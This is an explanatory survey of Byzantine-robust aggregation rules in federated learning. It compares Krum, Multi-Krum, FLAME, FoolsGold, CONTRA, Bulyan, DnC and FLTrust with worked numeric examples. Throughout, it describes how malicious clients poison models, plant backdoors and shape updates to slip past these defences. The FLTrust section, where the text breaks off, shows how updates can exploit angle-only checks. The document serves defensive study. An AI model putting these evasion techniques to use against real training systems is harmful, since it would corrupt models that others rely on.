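# Byzantine-robust aggregation rules in federated learning: how they compare on shared benchmarks and against adaptive attackers

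## What happens in a round of federated learning, and what can a malicious client do?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties, called clients, hold and do not share. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, whose photos and typed text are useful for training but often too private to collect. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank among the systems that use federated learning.

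Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check that an update came from honest training. Byzantine-robust aggregation rules combine the updates so as to limit the damage from a minority of bad ones. The word "Byzantine" comes from distributed systems theory, where it describes a component that may behave in any way.

### One round

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the error fastest. Training means taking many small steps the other way. In federated learning, following the template of Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a round runs like this:

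1. The server picks the clients for the round. Phones may qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends these clients the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client trains on its own data and computes an update.
4. The server collects the updates, leaving out clients that are too slow, and applies an aggregation rule that turns them into a single vector.
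5. The server changes the global model by that vector.

An update has one coordinate for each parameter. One small image-recognition network tested by McMahan and colleagues has 1,663,370 parameters, so each client sends that many numbers per round. A typical application on mobile devices needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each.

The training algorithm determines what the client computes in step 3. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), the client computes one gradient at the current parameters *w* and sends it to the server. The server averages the clients' gradients into *g* and sets the new parameters to *w* − *ηg*, where the learning rate *η* controls the size of the change.

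In FedAvg (federated averaging), the client takes many steps before it reports to the server. A client that makes 20 passes through 600 examples in batches of 50 takes 240 steps. It then sends its new parameters, and the server averages the clients' models. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters because phones have more spare computing power than upload bandwidth. Averaging works only because all clients start the round from the same model. When they averaged two digit-recognition models, the result was bad if the models had started from different random parameters, but better than either model alone if they had shared a starting point.

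FedOpt generalises FedAvg. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020) observed in *Adaptive Federated Optimization* that averaging the clients' models is the same as adding the average of their changes to the old model. The server can therefore treat the negative of that average change as a gradient (a "pseudo-gradient") and pass it to any optimiser. This could be one with a larger or smaller learning rate, or an adaptive one such as Adam, which uses earlier rounds to adjust the step for each coordinate. FedAvg is the special case in which the clients and the server both use plain gradient descent and the server's learning rate is 1. Adaptive methods are better suited to the server because clients usually have too little data for reliable statistics and often keep no memory between rounds (*FDA-Opt*, 2025).

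*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large benchmark of attacks and defences under two algorithms labelled FedSGD and FedOpt. Its FedOpt uses a server learning rate of 1, which in effect makes it FedAvg under Reddi and colleagues' definition. The benchmark therefore compares one local step with several and does not test server-side optimisers.

### Why one client can take over the mean

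Suppose that in a round with ten clients, nine honest clients each send a change of 1.0 for one parameter, and a malicious client sends −19. The mean is (9 − 19)/10 = −1.0, so the server moves the parameter by 1.0 in the wrong direction.

The attacker could have produced any other result just as easily. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no weighted sum of the updates with nonzero weights withstands even one malicious client. To make the mean of *n* updates equal a vector *U*, the client sends *nU* minus the sum of everyone else's updates; in the example, 10 × (−1.0) − 9 = −19. Weighting clients by the size of their datasets, as McMahan and colleagues did, changes only the update the attacker has to send. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but, as Blanchard and colleagues note, it would first have to identify the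 attacker.

This is a worst case. To use the exact formula, the attacker must know the other clients' updates. An attacker who doesn't know them can still ruin the round by sending an enormous update, but has less control over where the model ends up. The attacker also has to take part in a round, which may happen once or never in a federation of millions of phones.

### What attackers can send, want and know

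From here on, a malicious client is one that can send any update and can coordinate with other malicious clients. The number of clients in a round is *n*, and the number of malicious clients a rule is set to tolerate is *f*. No rule can give a general guarantee once half the clients in a round are malicious, so the theory requires *f* to be less than half of *n*.

An attacker who controls the device can write the update directly, which is called model poisoning. An attacker who controls only the training data is limited to data poisoning, for instance by changing labels, and the client then follows the server's training instructions on bad data. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, because the attacker can send any update that data poisoning could produce. Researchers have long asked how much weaker data poisoning is. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 values to tamper with,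 far fewer than the number of parameters in a modern network, and many vectors are not the gradient of any possible image.

For convex losses, which have no separate local minima to get stuck in, *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves that poisoning data and sending malicious gradients are essentially equivalent in what they can make the trained model converge to. Neural networks have non-convex losses. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024), Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier attacked an image classifier by searching for images whose gradients imitate a malicious gradient. In some settings, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced the classifier to random guessing. Their attacker knew the model's current parameters and recomputed the poison at every step, so it was much more capable than a person with some mislabelled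 photos. Even so, data poisoning was less effective overall than sending malicious gradients directly.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) found that, even for convex losses, arbitrary updates can harm generalisation, meaning performance on data outside the training set, more than data poisoning can. The paper measures this harm by how much the trained model can change when one honest training example changes. Under an aggregation rule that is optimal by earlier criteria, data poisoning worsens this measure by an amount of order *f*/(*n* − *f*), while arbitrary updates can worsen it by about the square root of that fraction, which is larger. The proof of this gap covers only rounds in which at least a third of the clients are malicious. Most experiments use fewer, and *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025)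 describes 20% as a common benchmark.

As for what attackers want, an untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. It need not be dramatic. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the case of a model that would have reached 85% and stops somewhere between 78% and 82%; the operator, with nothing to compare it to, may take that for the best the model can do. A backdoor attack leaves ordinary accuracy alone and makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on inputs with a chosen feature. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them "bird". Afterwards anyone can have a green car classified as a bird by adding the mark. The feature can also be something natural, so that the model takes all green cars for birds and nobody has to alter a picture. (Some authors call all such attacks "targeted"; others keep that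 word for attacks on particular inputs.)

Experiments need a separate measure for each goal. Accuracy under attack is the global model's accuracy on ordinary test data when some clients are malicious. Researchers compare it with clean accuracy, which is measured with no malicious clients. Attack success rate is the share of poisoned test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Accuracy alone is a very poor measure of backdoors. In one set of image-classification tests by Zhang and colleagues, Krum and the coordinate-wise median had average accuracies of 75.0% and 76.1% under data poisoning, but the attack succeeded 7.9% of the time against Krum and 51.6% against the median.

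Attackers' knowledge varies just as much. At a minimum, they have the data on the clients they control. If they have broken into the devices, they also have the global model, because the server sends it to every participant. With the data and the model, they can compute an honest update and reverse it. Attackers who can also see the honest clients' updates can calculate how much these normally vary and keep a harmful update within that range. If they also know the aggregation rule, they can search for the most damaging update that the rule will let through. An attack designed this way against the rule in use is called an adaptive attack.

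How much of this knowledge to assume an attacker has is a matter of judgement. An attacker is unlikely in practice to see every honest client's data and model, and *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) treats that case as an upper bound on the threat. It is more plausible that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, since a company might publish it to win trust. An attacker who does not know the rule can guess one and design an attack against it, which may also work against the real rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues are stricter than most and regard only two of the possible combinations as realistic. In one, the attacker poisons data once, in advance, without seeing the model. In the other, the attacker controls devices, sees the model and adapts the updates from round to round.

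### How a server can compare updates

The server sees only the clients' update vectors, and most rules use one or more of three measurements. The L2 norm is the length of an update, computed as the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Euclidean distance is the L2 norm of the difference between two updates. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two updates, which equals the sum of the products of their matching coordinates divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction).

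Suppose an honest client sends (3, 4), an update of length 5. Three other updates compare with it as follows.

| Other update | L2 norm | Distance from (3, 4) | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 7.07 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | 10 | −1 |

The last update is the honest one reversed, so its length is unchanged and cannot reveal the reversal. The update (6, 8) is twice as long as it should be, which cosine similarity cannot detect. Distance is affected by both changes but does not show whether the direction or the length changed. A server that relies on only one of these measurements therefore lets an attacker make some changes undetected.

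### Honest clients also differ

Telling honest updates from malicious ones by length, distance or angle is much easier when all honest clients send nearly the same update. They roughly do when their datasets are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning independent random samples from one distribution. Real client data is usually non-IID, because what one person types or photographs is not representative of everyone. An honest client with unusual data sends an unusual update, which may look much like an attacker's by these measures.

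Researchers mostly reproduce this by splitting a public dataset among simulated clients. For an IID split, they deal out the examples at random. A common non-IID method is the Dirichlet partition, which uses a probability distribution that generates random shares adding up to 1. With an image dataset, the experimenter draws one share per client for each class and divides that class's images accordingly. A parameter, alpha, controls how unequal the shares are. A large alpha gives every client about the same part of every class, while an alpha close to zero can give one client nearly all the images of a class. Zhang and colleagues use 0.5 for their non-IID tests.

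What a malicious client can do also depends on the size of the federation. A cross-silo federation joins a few institutions, typically 2 to 100, that take part in every round. The server can identify each one and keep a record of what it sends, but a malicious member can also attack in every round. A cross-device federation may have up to ten billion devices, and the server samples a small fraction of them each round. With a million devices, 1,000 rounds and 1,000 devices per round, a device takes part once on average, so a malicious device gets few chances to attack and the server has no history for it. The number of malicious clients sampled also changes from round to round, so any fixed *f* is a guess.

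### Identifying malicious clients and limiting the harm

A server can try to identify malicious clients or to keep the global model close to what honest clients alone would have produced. Papers on robust aggregation often switch between these aims without saying so, although success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

In the ten-client example, a server that recognises the −19 as an attack and drops it gets a mean of 1.0. A server that takes the median also gets 1.0, without having to identify the attack. A server that limits each update to a length of 1 and then averages gets (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so the attacker still has some influence, but the parameter moves in the right direction.

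Rules that discard updates may not identify malicious clients. Krum, in its basic form, keeps one update per round and discards all the others, most of which are honest. Discarding an update is a decision about one vector in one round, whereas a method such as FLDetector, which Khan and colleagues include in their survey, gives clients suspicion scores and removes suspected ones from training. Even correct identification can come too late, since a single malicious update may be enough to plant a backdoor.

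Formal guarantees limit the harm malicious clients can do. Blanchard and colleagues require the rule's output to point, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient. Boudou and colleagues use a newer definition, which must hold for every group of *n* − *f* updates because the server does not know which group is the honest one. The squared distance between the rule's output and the group's mean must be no more than a constant, *κ*, times the group's variance in the direction where its updates vary most. No rule can have a *κ* below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), which for ten clients is 1/8 with one malicious client and 2 with four. If the honest clients all send the same update, their variance is zero and the rule must return exactly that update. The more their data differ, the further malicious clients can pull the output away from the honest mean without breaking the guarantee.

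## How do Krum, FLAME, FoolsGold and CONTRA compare clients with one another?

Krum, FLAME, FoolsGold and CONTRA use no trusted data, so they can assess a client's update only by comparing it with other clients' updates. Krum and FLAME reject updates that lie far from most of the others, while FoolsGold and CONTRA reduce the influence of updates that are too similar to another client's. Krum is designed for a minority of clients that might send anything, whereas FoolsGold and CONTRA are designed for groups of malicious clients, often run by one person, that all push the model in the same direction.

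### Krum

Before proposing Krum, Blanchard and colleagues considered a simpler rule, which picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two malicious clients can defeat it. One sends a vector so far away that the mean of all the updates moves a long way from the honest ones, and the other sends that mean. No point has a smaller sum of squared distances than the mean, so the server picks the second client's update. The server could instead examine every group of *n* − *f* updates and keep only the most tightly packed one, but with 50 clients and *f* = 10 there are about ten billion groups.

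Krum avoids both problems by scoring each update on its nearest neighbours alone. The server computes the squared Euclidean distance from update *V*ᵢ to every other update, keeps the *n* − *f* − 2 smallest values and adds them up:

*s*(*i*) = Σ ‖*V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ‖², summed over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates *V*ⱼ nearest to *V*ᵢ

Krum then outputs the single update with the lowest score. Suppose five clients each send a change for one parameter, and the server sets *f* to 1. Four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, and a malicious client sends −5. Each score is the sum of 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 squared distances.

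| Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1.6 | 0.09 + 0.25 | 0.34 |
| −5 | 36 + 37.21 | 73.21 |

Krum outputs 1.1, while the mean of the four honest updates is 1.25. Plain averaging would have left the parameter unchanged, because the mean of all five updates is 0. Among the honest clients, the one at 1.6 has the worst score, nearly seven times the selected client's. If its data are unusual, it will probably score badly in every round, and the model will learn little from it.

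Krum can also select a malicious client's update. If the malicious client had sent 1.45 instead of −5, its score would have been 0.045, the lowest of the five, and Krum would have output 1.45. This would do little harm because 1.45 lies among the honest values. Under the original theorem, Krum can likewise select a malicious update, but there is a limit on how far that update can be from the true gradient.

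The theorem requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so five clients allow for one malicious client, and ten allow for three. Every update then has at least one honest update among its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, even if all *f* malicious ones are there too. Krum selects a malicious update only if its score is no higher than that of any honest update. Distances among honest updates limit the honest scores, because a malicious update among an honest client's nearest neighbours must be closer than some honest update that is not. These distances therefore also limit how far the selected update can be from the honest ones.

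Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient *g*. Write *d* for the number of parameters and *σ* for the typical error of an honest update in one coordinate, so that a whole honest update typically misses *g* by about √*d*·*σ*. The theorem then says that if

*η*(*n*, *f*)·√*d*·*σ* < ‖*g*‖,

Krum's average output is within *η*·√*d*·*σ* of *g* and so points in roughly the right direction. (A second part of the guarantee keeps the output from varying too wildly around that average.) The factor *η* depends only on the numbers of clients:

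*η*² = 2·[*n* − *f* + (*f*(*n* − *f* − 2) + *f*²(*n* − *f* − 1)) / (*n* − 2*f* − 2)]

With five clients, one of them malicious, *η* is about 4.2, and an honest update's error must stay below roughly a quarter of the gradient's length. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, *η* is about 36, and the limit falls below 3%. Clients can reduce the error by computing each gradient on more examples, but the error falls only with the square root of the number of examples.

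As training approaches a solution, the gradient shrinks but the error may not, so the condition eventually fails. The accompanying convergence theorem therefore guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat. Malicious clients can exploit the noise in that region to steer the model. The region may be a poor solution, so the theorem does not guarantee good accuracy. It also does not cover non-IID data, because it assumes that honest clients draw their updates from one distribution, and clients with different datasets do not.

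### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the *m* updates with the lowest scores, so it wastes less of the clients' work. In the example, *m* = 4 gives 1.25, the honest mean, and *m* = 2 gives 1.05. The rule is the same as Krum when *m* = 1 and the plain mean when *m* = *n*. Researchers use different values of *m*, which matters when comparing their results. A common choice is *m* = *n* − *f*, which drops the *f* updates with the highest scores.

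Blanchard and colleagues proposed a slower variant that picks one update with Krum, removes it from the list and starts again. They sketched a proof for that variant but left the one-pass version open. *Supplementary proofs*, the technical supplement to a 2019 training system called AggregaThor, offers a proof for the one-pass version with *m* up to *n* − *f* − 2, again for honest updates drawn from a single distribution. The proof has a gap because it tries to bound the worst-scoring of the *m* chosen updates with an inequality that holds only for the best-scoring one. The supplement also estimates that, when nobody attacks, training runs at about √(*m*/*n*) of the speed of plain averaging. For 100 clients and *f* = 20, this is 88% with *m* = 78, compared with 10% for Krum.

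Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. It is a different kind of proof because it makes no assumption about how the honest updates are distributed. Their robustness coefficient, *κ**, is the smallest *κ* for which a rule's output is guaranteed to have a squared distance from the honest mean of at most *κ* times the variance. Boudou and colleagues use a similar guarantee, but they measure variance only in the direction where it is greatest, while *κ** is defined using the variance in all directions together.

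Bareilles and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on *κ** for both rules but could not calculate it exactly. Krum's coefficient is at most (√2 + 1)²·(*n* − *f*)/(*n* − 2*f*). The factor (√2 + 1)² is about 5.83, compared with 6 in an earlier analysis. The table gives their bounds for 100 clients. The Multi-Krum column is for *m* = *n* − *f*, the setting with the lowest upper bound.

| Malicious clients | Krum | Multi-Krum | Lower limit for any rule |
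|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 to 6.56 | 0.50 to 2.62 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1.58 to 7.77 | 1.33 to 4.43 | 0.33 |

If a server could use the update of one honest client chosen at random, the ratio of squared distance to variance would average 1. With 20 malicious clients, Krum's output can be at worst 2.8 times as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update (the square root of 7.77), and Multi-Krum's 2.1 times. The ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust, although they are consistent with practitioners' preference for it. Averaging only a few updates does not improve the upper bound. When malicious clients are rare, the bound starts to fall only once *m* exceeds about 17% of *n*.

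Their version of the score also counts one more neighbour than the original, and their theorem requires only *n* > 2*f*. A benchmark that follows one definition may therefore allow a value of *f* that the other rules out.

### FLAME

Krum compares updates by Euclidean distance, which mixes length and direction. Most later rules measure direction separately. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (Wang, Hu and Zou, 2023) classifies 24 defences by the measurements they use, and 17 of them, including FLAME, FoolsGold and CONTRA, use cosine similarity.

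*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) is designed to stop backdoors. It has one step for updates that point in an unusual direction, one for updates that point in an ordinary direction but are very long, and one for updates that the attacker has shaped to resemble honest ones in both direction and length.

In FLAME, the server computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of clients and passes these distances to HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points and labels the rest as outliers. HDBSCAN can normally find several groups, but FLAME sets the minimum group size to *n*/2 + 1, so there can be only one group, and it must contain a majority of the clients. The server drops the clients outside this group.

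Defences before FLAME sorted the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one. This removes honest clients even in rounds without an attack. It also fails if an attacker plants several different backdoors at once, since some malicious updates may then be grouped with the honest ones. FLAME has no fixed number of groups for an attacker to exploit.

Cosine distance ignores length, so lengthening an update does not change the result of this step. The second step therefore limits length. The server takes the median length *S* of all *n* updates, including rejected ones, and shortens any remaining update longer than *S* to exactly *S*. If most clients are honest, *S* lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates, whatever the attacker submits. Nguyen and colleagues found that honest updates become shorter in later rounds. The median shrinks with them, whereas a fixed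 limit that was right at the start would become too loose.

In the five-client example, clustering removes −5 because it points the opposite way from the other four updates. The median length of all five updates is 1.3, so the server shortens 1.6 to 1.3 and averages 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.3 to get 1.175. If the malicious client had sent +5, clustering would have kept it because it points the same way as the honest updates, and clipping would have shortened it to 1.3.

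The third step deals with malicious updates that neither clustering nor clipping affects much. The server adds random Gaussian noise to every parameter of the new global model, with standard deviation *λS*, where *λ* = (1/*ε*)·√(2 ln(1.25/*δ*)). The formula comes from differential privacy, a property of randomised algorithms under which changing one record in a dataset can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^*ε*, apart from a small allowance *δ*. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to a clean and a poisoned dataset, reasoning that if training would produce nearly the same models from both, the poison has had little effect. Too much noise ruins the model, so clustering and clipping serve partly to reduce the amount needed.

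Nguyen and colleagues prove their argument for this step only for linear models and rely on experiments for neural networks. They also use the clipping limit to approximate how strongly the poisoned data can affect the model. In the network with 1,663,370 parameters that McMahan and colleagues tested, noise with standard deviation *λS* in every parameter adds up to a vector about 1,290*λ* times as long as the median update. To keep the noise no longer than the median update, *λ* must be below about 0.0008. With *δ* at 0.00001, that corresponds to an *ε* of about 6,000, and a bound of *e*^6000 on a ratio of probabilities rules out practically nothing. Any evidence that noise at this level removes backdoors therefore has to come from experiments.

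FLAME needs an honest majority in every round, both for the clustering and for the median. *FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) points out that once malicious clients outnumber honest ones, the largest cluster may be theirs, so the server can no longer use cluster size to identify honest clients. FLAME's published algorithm computes cosine distances between the clients' complete models, but the paper's text refers to updates, so programmers have to choose which to compare. The two choices could produce different clusters, because complete models that all started from the same parameters have much smaller angles between them than their updates do.

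### FoolsGold

An attacker who can open many accounts, called sybils, can outnumber the honest clients. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, using ten honest clients, each holding images of a different handwritten digit, and a server that averaged the clients' updates. One malicious client that labelled its images of 1 as 7 caused the model to misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two such clients raised this to 96.2%, because they outnumbered the only honest client that had any 1s.

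Rules that trust the majority make this worse when the sybils are more alike than the honest clients. A tight group of sybils gets low Krum scores, and honest clients with different data get high ones. Fung and colleagues therefore reversed the logic. Sybils share a goal, so over many rounds their updates should point in more similar directions than those of honest clients with different data. FoolsGold gives a client less weight the more closely it resembles any other client, as follows:

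1. The server adds up all the updates each client has sent so far. Individual updates vary with the examples a client happens to draw, and a running total shows the client's overall direction more clearly.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. For deep networks it uses only the final layer, and it can give more weight to the parameters that matter most for the model's answers.
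3. It notes each client's highest similarity with any other client.
4. It reduces the similarities of clients that may resemble a sybil by accident. If client *j*'s highest similarity is greater than client *i*'s, the server multiplies the similarity counted against *i* by the ratio of *i*'s highest value to *j*'s. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
5. It sets each client's weight to 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
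6. It pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 with the function ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) + 0.5, where *a* is the rescaled weight, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. At the standard setting, weights below about 0.38 become 0 and weights above about 0.62 become 1.

If two sybils have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and an honest client has a similarity of 0.3 to both, pardoning multiplies the honest client's 0.3 by 0.3/0.9, which gives 0.1. The weights are then 0.1 for each sybil and 0.9 for the honest client, or 0.11 and 1 after rescaling. A hundred sybils with a weight of 0.11 each would together have eleven times the honest client's weight, so the last step sets the sybils' weights to 0 and leaves the honest client's at 1.

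FoolsGold would assign the same weights if the two similar clients were honest and the third were a lone attacker, leaving the attacker as the only client with any weight. FoolsGold therefore depends on honest clients having clearly different data, and it cannot recognise an attacker who uses a single account. Fung and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation and recommend combining FoolsGold with a rule such as Multi-Krum. They also leave very long updates to other defences, so when FoolsGold is used alone, a lone attacker can send an update of any length.

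FoolsGold does not need an estimate of *f*. It requires only that at least one honest client hold data for each class, and Fung and colleagues' tests include one with 990 sybils and 10 honest clients. The rescaling step assumes that at least one client is honest, but it guarantees full weight to only one client, so the server may reduce the weight of honest clients even when nobody is attacking. Fung and colleagues ran their main experiments without the running totals or the extra weight for important parameters, which they tested separately, so the main results are for a simpler rule than the full algorithm.

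### CONTRA

*CONTRA* (Awan, Luo and Li, 2021) keeps FoolsGold's rule that a client is suspicious when its updates are very similar to those of other clients, but not when they are unlike anyone else's. It changes how the server measures similarity and adds a client reputation that carries over from round to round.

In CONTRA, as in FoolsGold, the server adds up each client's past updates and computes cosine similarities between the totals. It then averages each client's *k* highest similarities to get the client's alignment level, *τ*. For a client with similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, FoolsGold would start from 0.9, while CONTRA with *k* = 3 would use 0.4. Averaging reduces the harm to an honest client from one chance resemblance, but it also helps a pair of sybils, so *k* should be close to the number of other sybils each sybil resembles. Awan and colleagues suggest setting *k* from an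 estimate of the number of attackers, which FoolsGold was designed not to need.

The server multiplies each client's update by a weight that starts at 1 − *τ* and is then rescaled and pushed towards the extremes, much as in FoolsGold. Awan and colleagues call this weight a learning rate, but the server applies it after the client has finished training. The server also adjusts each client's reputation *r*, which starts at 1. It subtracts a fixed amount (0.1 for image tasks and 0.05 for a dataset of loans) if *τ* is above a preset threshold, and adds the same amount otherwise. It then divides all reputations by the highest one.

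Reputation affects who takes part in later rounds. If the server wants a fraction *C* of the clients in each round, it gives each client a selection probability of *C* + *C*(1 − *C*)·*r*, where *r* is the client's reputation. With *C* = 0.1, this is 0.19 for a client with a perfect reputation and 0.10 for a client with none, so the least trusted clients would be chosen about half as often as the most trusted. But Awan and colleagues also write that the server ranks clients by this number and takes the top ones. Taken literally, this would mean that clients chosen in the first round would gain reputation if they behaved well, move ahead of everyone who had not yet taken part, and be chosen again in the next round.

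CONTRA's printed algorithm has a similar problem with pardoning, a step it borrows from FoolsGold. The algorithm recalculates the similarities but then computes the weights from the old value of *τ*, so the recalculation has no effect. Anyone who implements CONTRA has to decide what was meant, so two benchmarks may be testing different rules under the same name.

Awan and colleagues assume that the malicious clients share a goal and that the honest clients together have data for every class. Their method is also weak against a single attacker. In one of their tests, a label-flipping attack succeeded more often with one malicious client than with 20. They propose adding Multi-Krum to handle this case.

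### Other rules that benchmarks include

The coordinate-wise median outputs the middle of the clients' values for each parameter separately. In the five-client example, it gives 1.1. In a model with many parameters, the medians may come from different clients, so the resulting vector may not match any client's update.

The trimmed mean also works on one parameter at a time. The server removes the *f* largest and *f* smallest values and averages the remaining *n* − 2*f*. In the example, it removes −5 and 1.6 and outputs 1.13.

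The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates, whereas the mean has the smallest sum of squared distances. Because the distances aren't squared, an update far from the others has much less influence on the geometric median than on the mean. There is no general formula for this point, so the server has to approximate it iteratively.

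Bulyan selects updates by distance, then averages each parameter separately. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, designed it after finding that an attacker could satisfy Krum's guarantee and still lead training to a bad solution. Honest updates differ a little in each of *d* coordinates, and these differences add up to a distance of around √*d* times the variation in one coordinate. An attacker can put that whole distance into a single coordinate and be no farther from the other updates than an honest client is. In a network with 1,663,370 parameters, the chosen parameter could be off by about 1,290 times the normal variation. Bulyan first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select *n* − 2*f* updates. For each parameter, it then averages the *n* − 4*f* selected values closest to their median, which removes a single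 extreme coordinate. It requires *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3, so it needs at least seven clients to withstand one attacker.

DnC, short for "divide and conquer", filters updates along the direction in which they differ most. The server takes a random subset of the parameters, subtracts the mean update and finds this direction by singular value decomposition. It removes the updates that lie furthest out along it, at either end, with the number removed depending on *f*. It repeats this with other random subsets and averages the updates that survive every time.

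### Assumptions and costs

The computation needed to compare every pair of clients grows roughly with the square of the number of clients. With 100 clients and 1,663,370 parameters, one pass over all 4,950 pairs takes about 8 billion coordinate comparisons; with 1,000 clients it takes about 830 billion. Rules that treat each parameter separately avoid this growth. In a simulation with 100 clients, Awan and colleagues found that 100 rounds took 29.4 seconds with CONTRA, compared with 18.4 seconds for a system of honest clients without it.

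FoolsGold and CONTRA must also store a vector for every client. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) lists this memory and the pairwise comparisons as limits on how many clients FoolsGold can handle. At four bytes per parameter, full vectors of this size for a million phones would take about 6.7 terabytes, although comparing only the final layer takes far less.

In the table, *d* is the number of parameters, and the costs show how the server's work grows, leaving out constant factors.

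| Rule | What it compares | What it assumes | Server's work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Euclidean distance to the nearest *n* − *f* − 2 updates | *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3; honest updates close together | *n*²(*d* + log *n*) |
| Multi-Krum | The same distances | As for Krum; *m* no larger than *n* − *f* | As for Krum, plus an average of *m* updates |
| FLAME | Cosine distance between all pairs; length against the median length | Honest majority in the round; most honest updates point in similar directions | *n*²*d*, plus clustering |
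| FoolsGold | Cosine similarity between clients' accumulated updates | Several sybils with one goal; honest clients with different data; every class held by an honest client | *n*² times the number of parameters compared, plus one stored vector per client |
| CONTRA | Average of the *k* highest cosine similarities between accumulated updates | Several malicious clients with one goal; a reasonable choice of *k*; every class covered by the honest clients | Each selected client against all stored vectors |
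| Coordinate-wise median | Values of one parameter at a time | Honest majority | *nd* log *n* with sorting |
| Trimmed mean | Values of one parameter at a time | *f* known and below *n*/2 | *nd* log *n* with sorting |
| Geometric median | Distance from a candidate point to every update | Honest majority | *nd* for each repeated step |
| Bulyan | Euclidean distance, then values of one parameter at a time | *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3 | *n*²*d* if the server reuses the distances, plus repeated selection and sorting |
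| DnC | Position along the direction of greatest variation | *f* known; malicious updates stand out in that direction | *n* times the number of sampled parameters, for each step of the decomposition and each repetition |

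## How do FLTrust and norm clipping judge an update against a reference?

When a server only compares clients with one another, a large enough group of malicious clients can change which updates look normal. FLTrust, norm clipping and centred clipping instead compare each update with a reference. The reference is an update the server computes from its own data in FLTrust, a maximum length in norm clipping, and the result of the previous round in centred clipping.

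### FLTrust

In *FLTrust* (2020), Cao, Fang and colleagues give the server a small, clean training set, called the root dataset. In every round the server trains the global model on this dataset, just as a client would on its own data, and obtains an update *g*₀. It then combines the clients' updates *g*ᵢ in three steps:

1. It gives each client a trust score, *TS*ᵢ = ReLU(cos(*g*ᵢ, *g*₀)). This is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the server's, with negative values replaced by 0.
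2. It rescales every update to the length of its own: *ḡ*ᵢ = (‖*g*₀‖/‖*g*ᵢ‖)·*g*ᵢ.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score: *g* = Σ *TS*ᵢ·*ḡ*ᵢ / Σ *TS*ᵢ.

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0) and three clients send (2, 0), (3, 4) and (−6, 8).

| Client's update | Cosine similarity with (1, 0) | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 62.5% |
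| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | 37.5% |
| (−6, 8) | −0.6 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0% |

The aggregate is (0.85, 0.30), whereas the plain mean would have been (−0.33, 4).

A client that sent (3, −4) instead of (3, 4) would also score 0.6, and the aggregate would be (0.85, −0.30). The score constrains only the angle to the reference, and in a model with many parameters, many directions share the same angle. After rescaling, an update with a score of 0.4 has 0.4 of the reference's length along the reference and 0.92 at right angles to it, so most of its effect is in directions that the score does not control.

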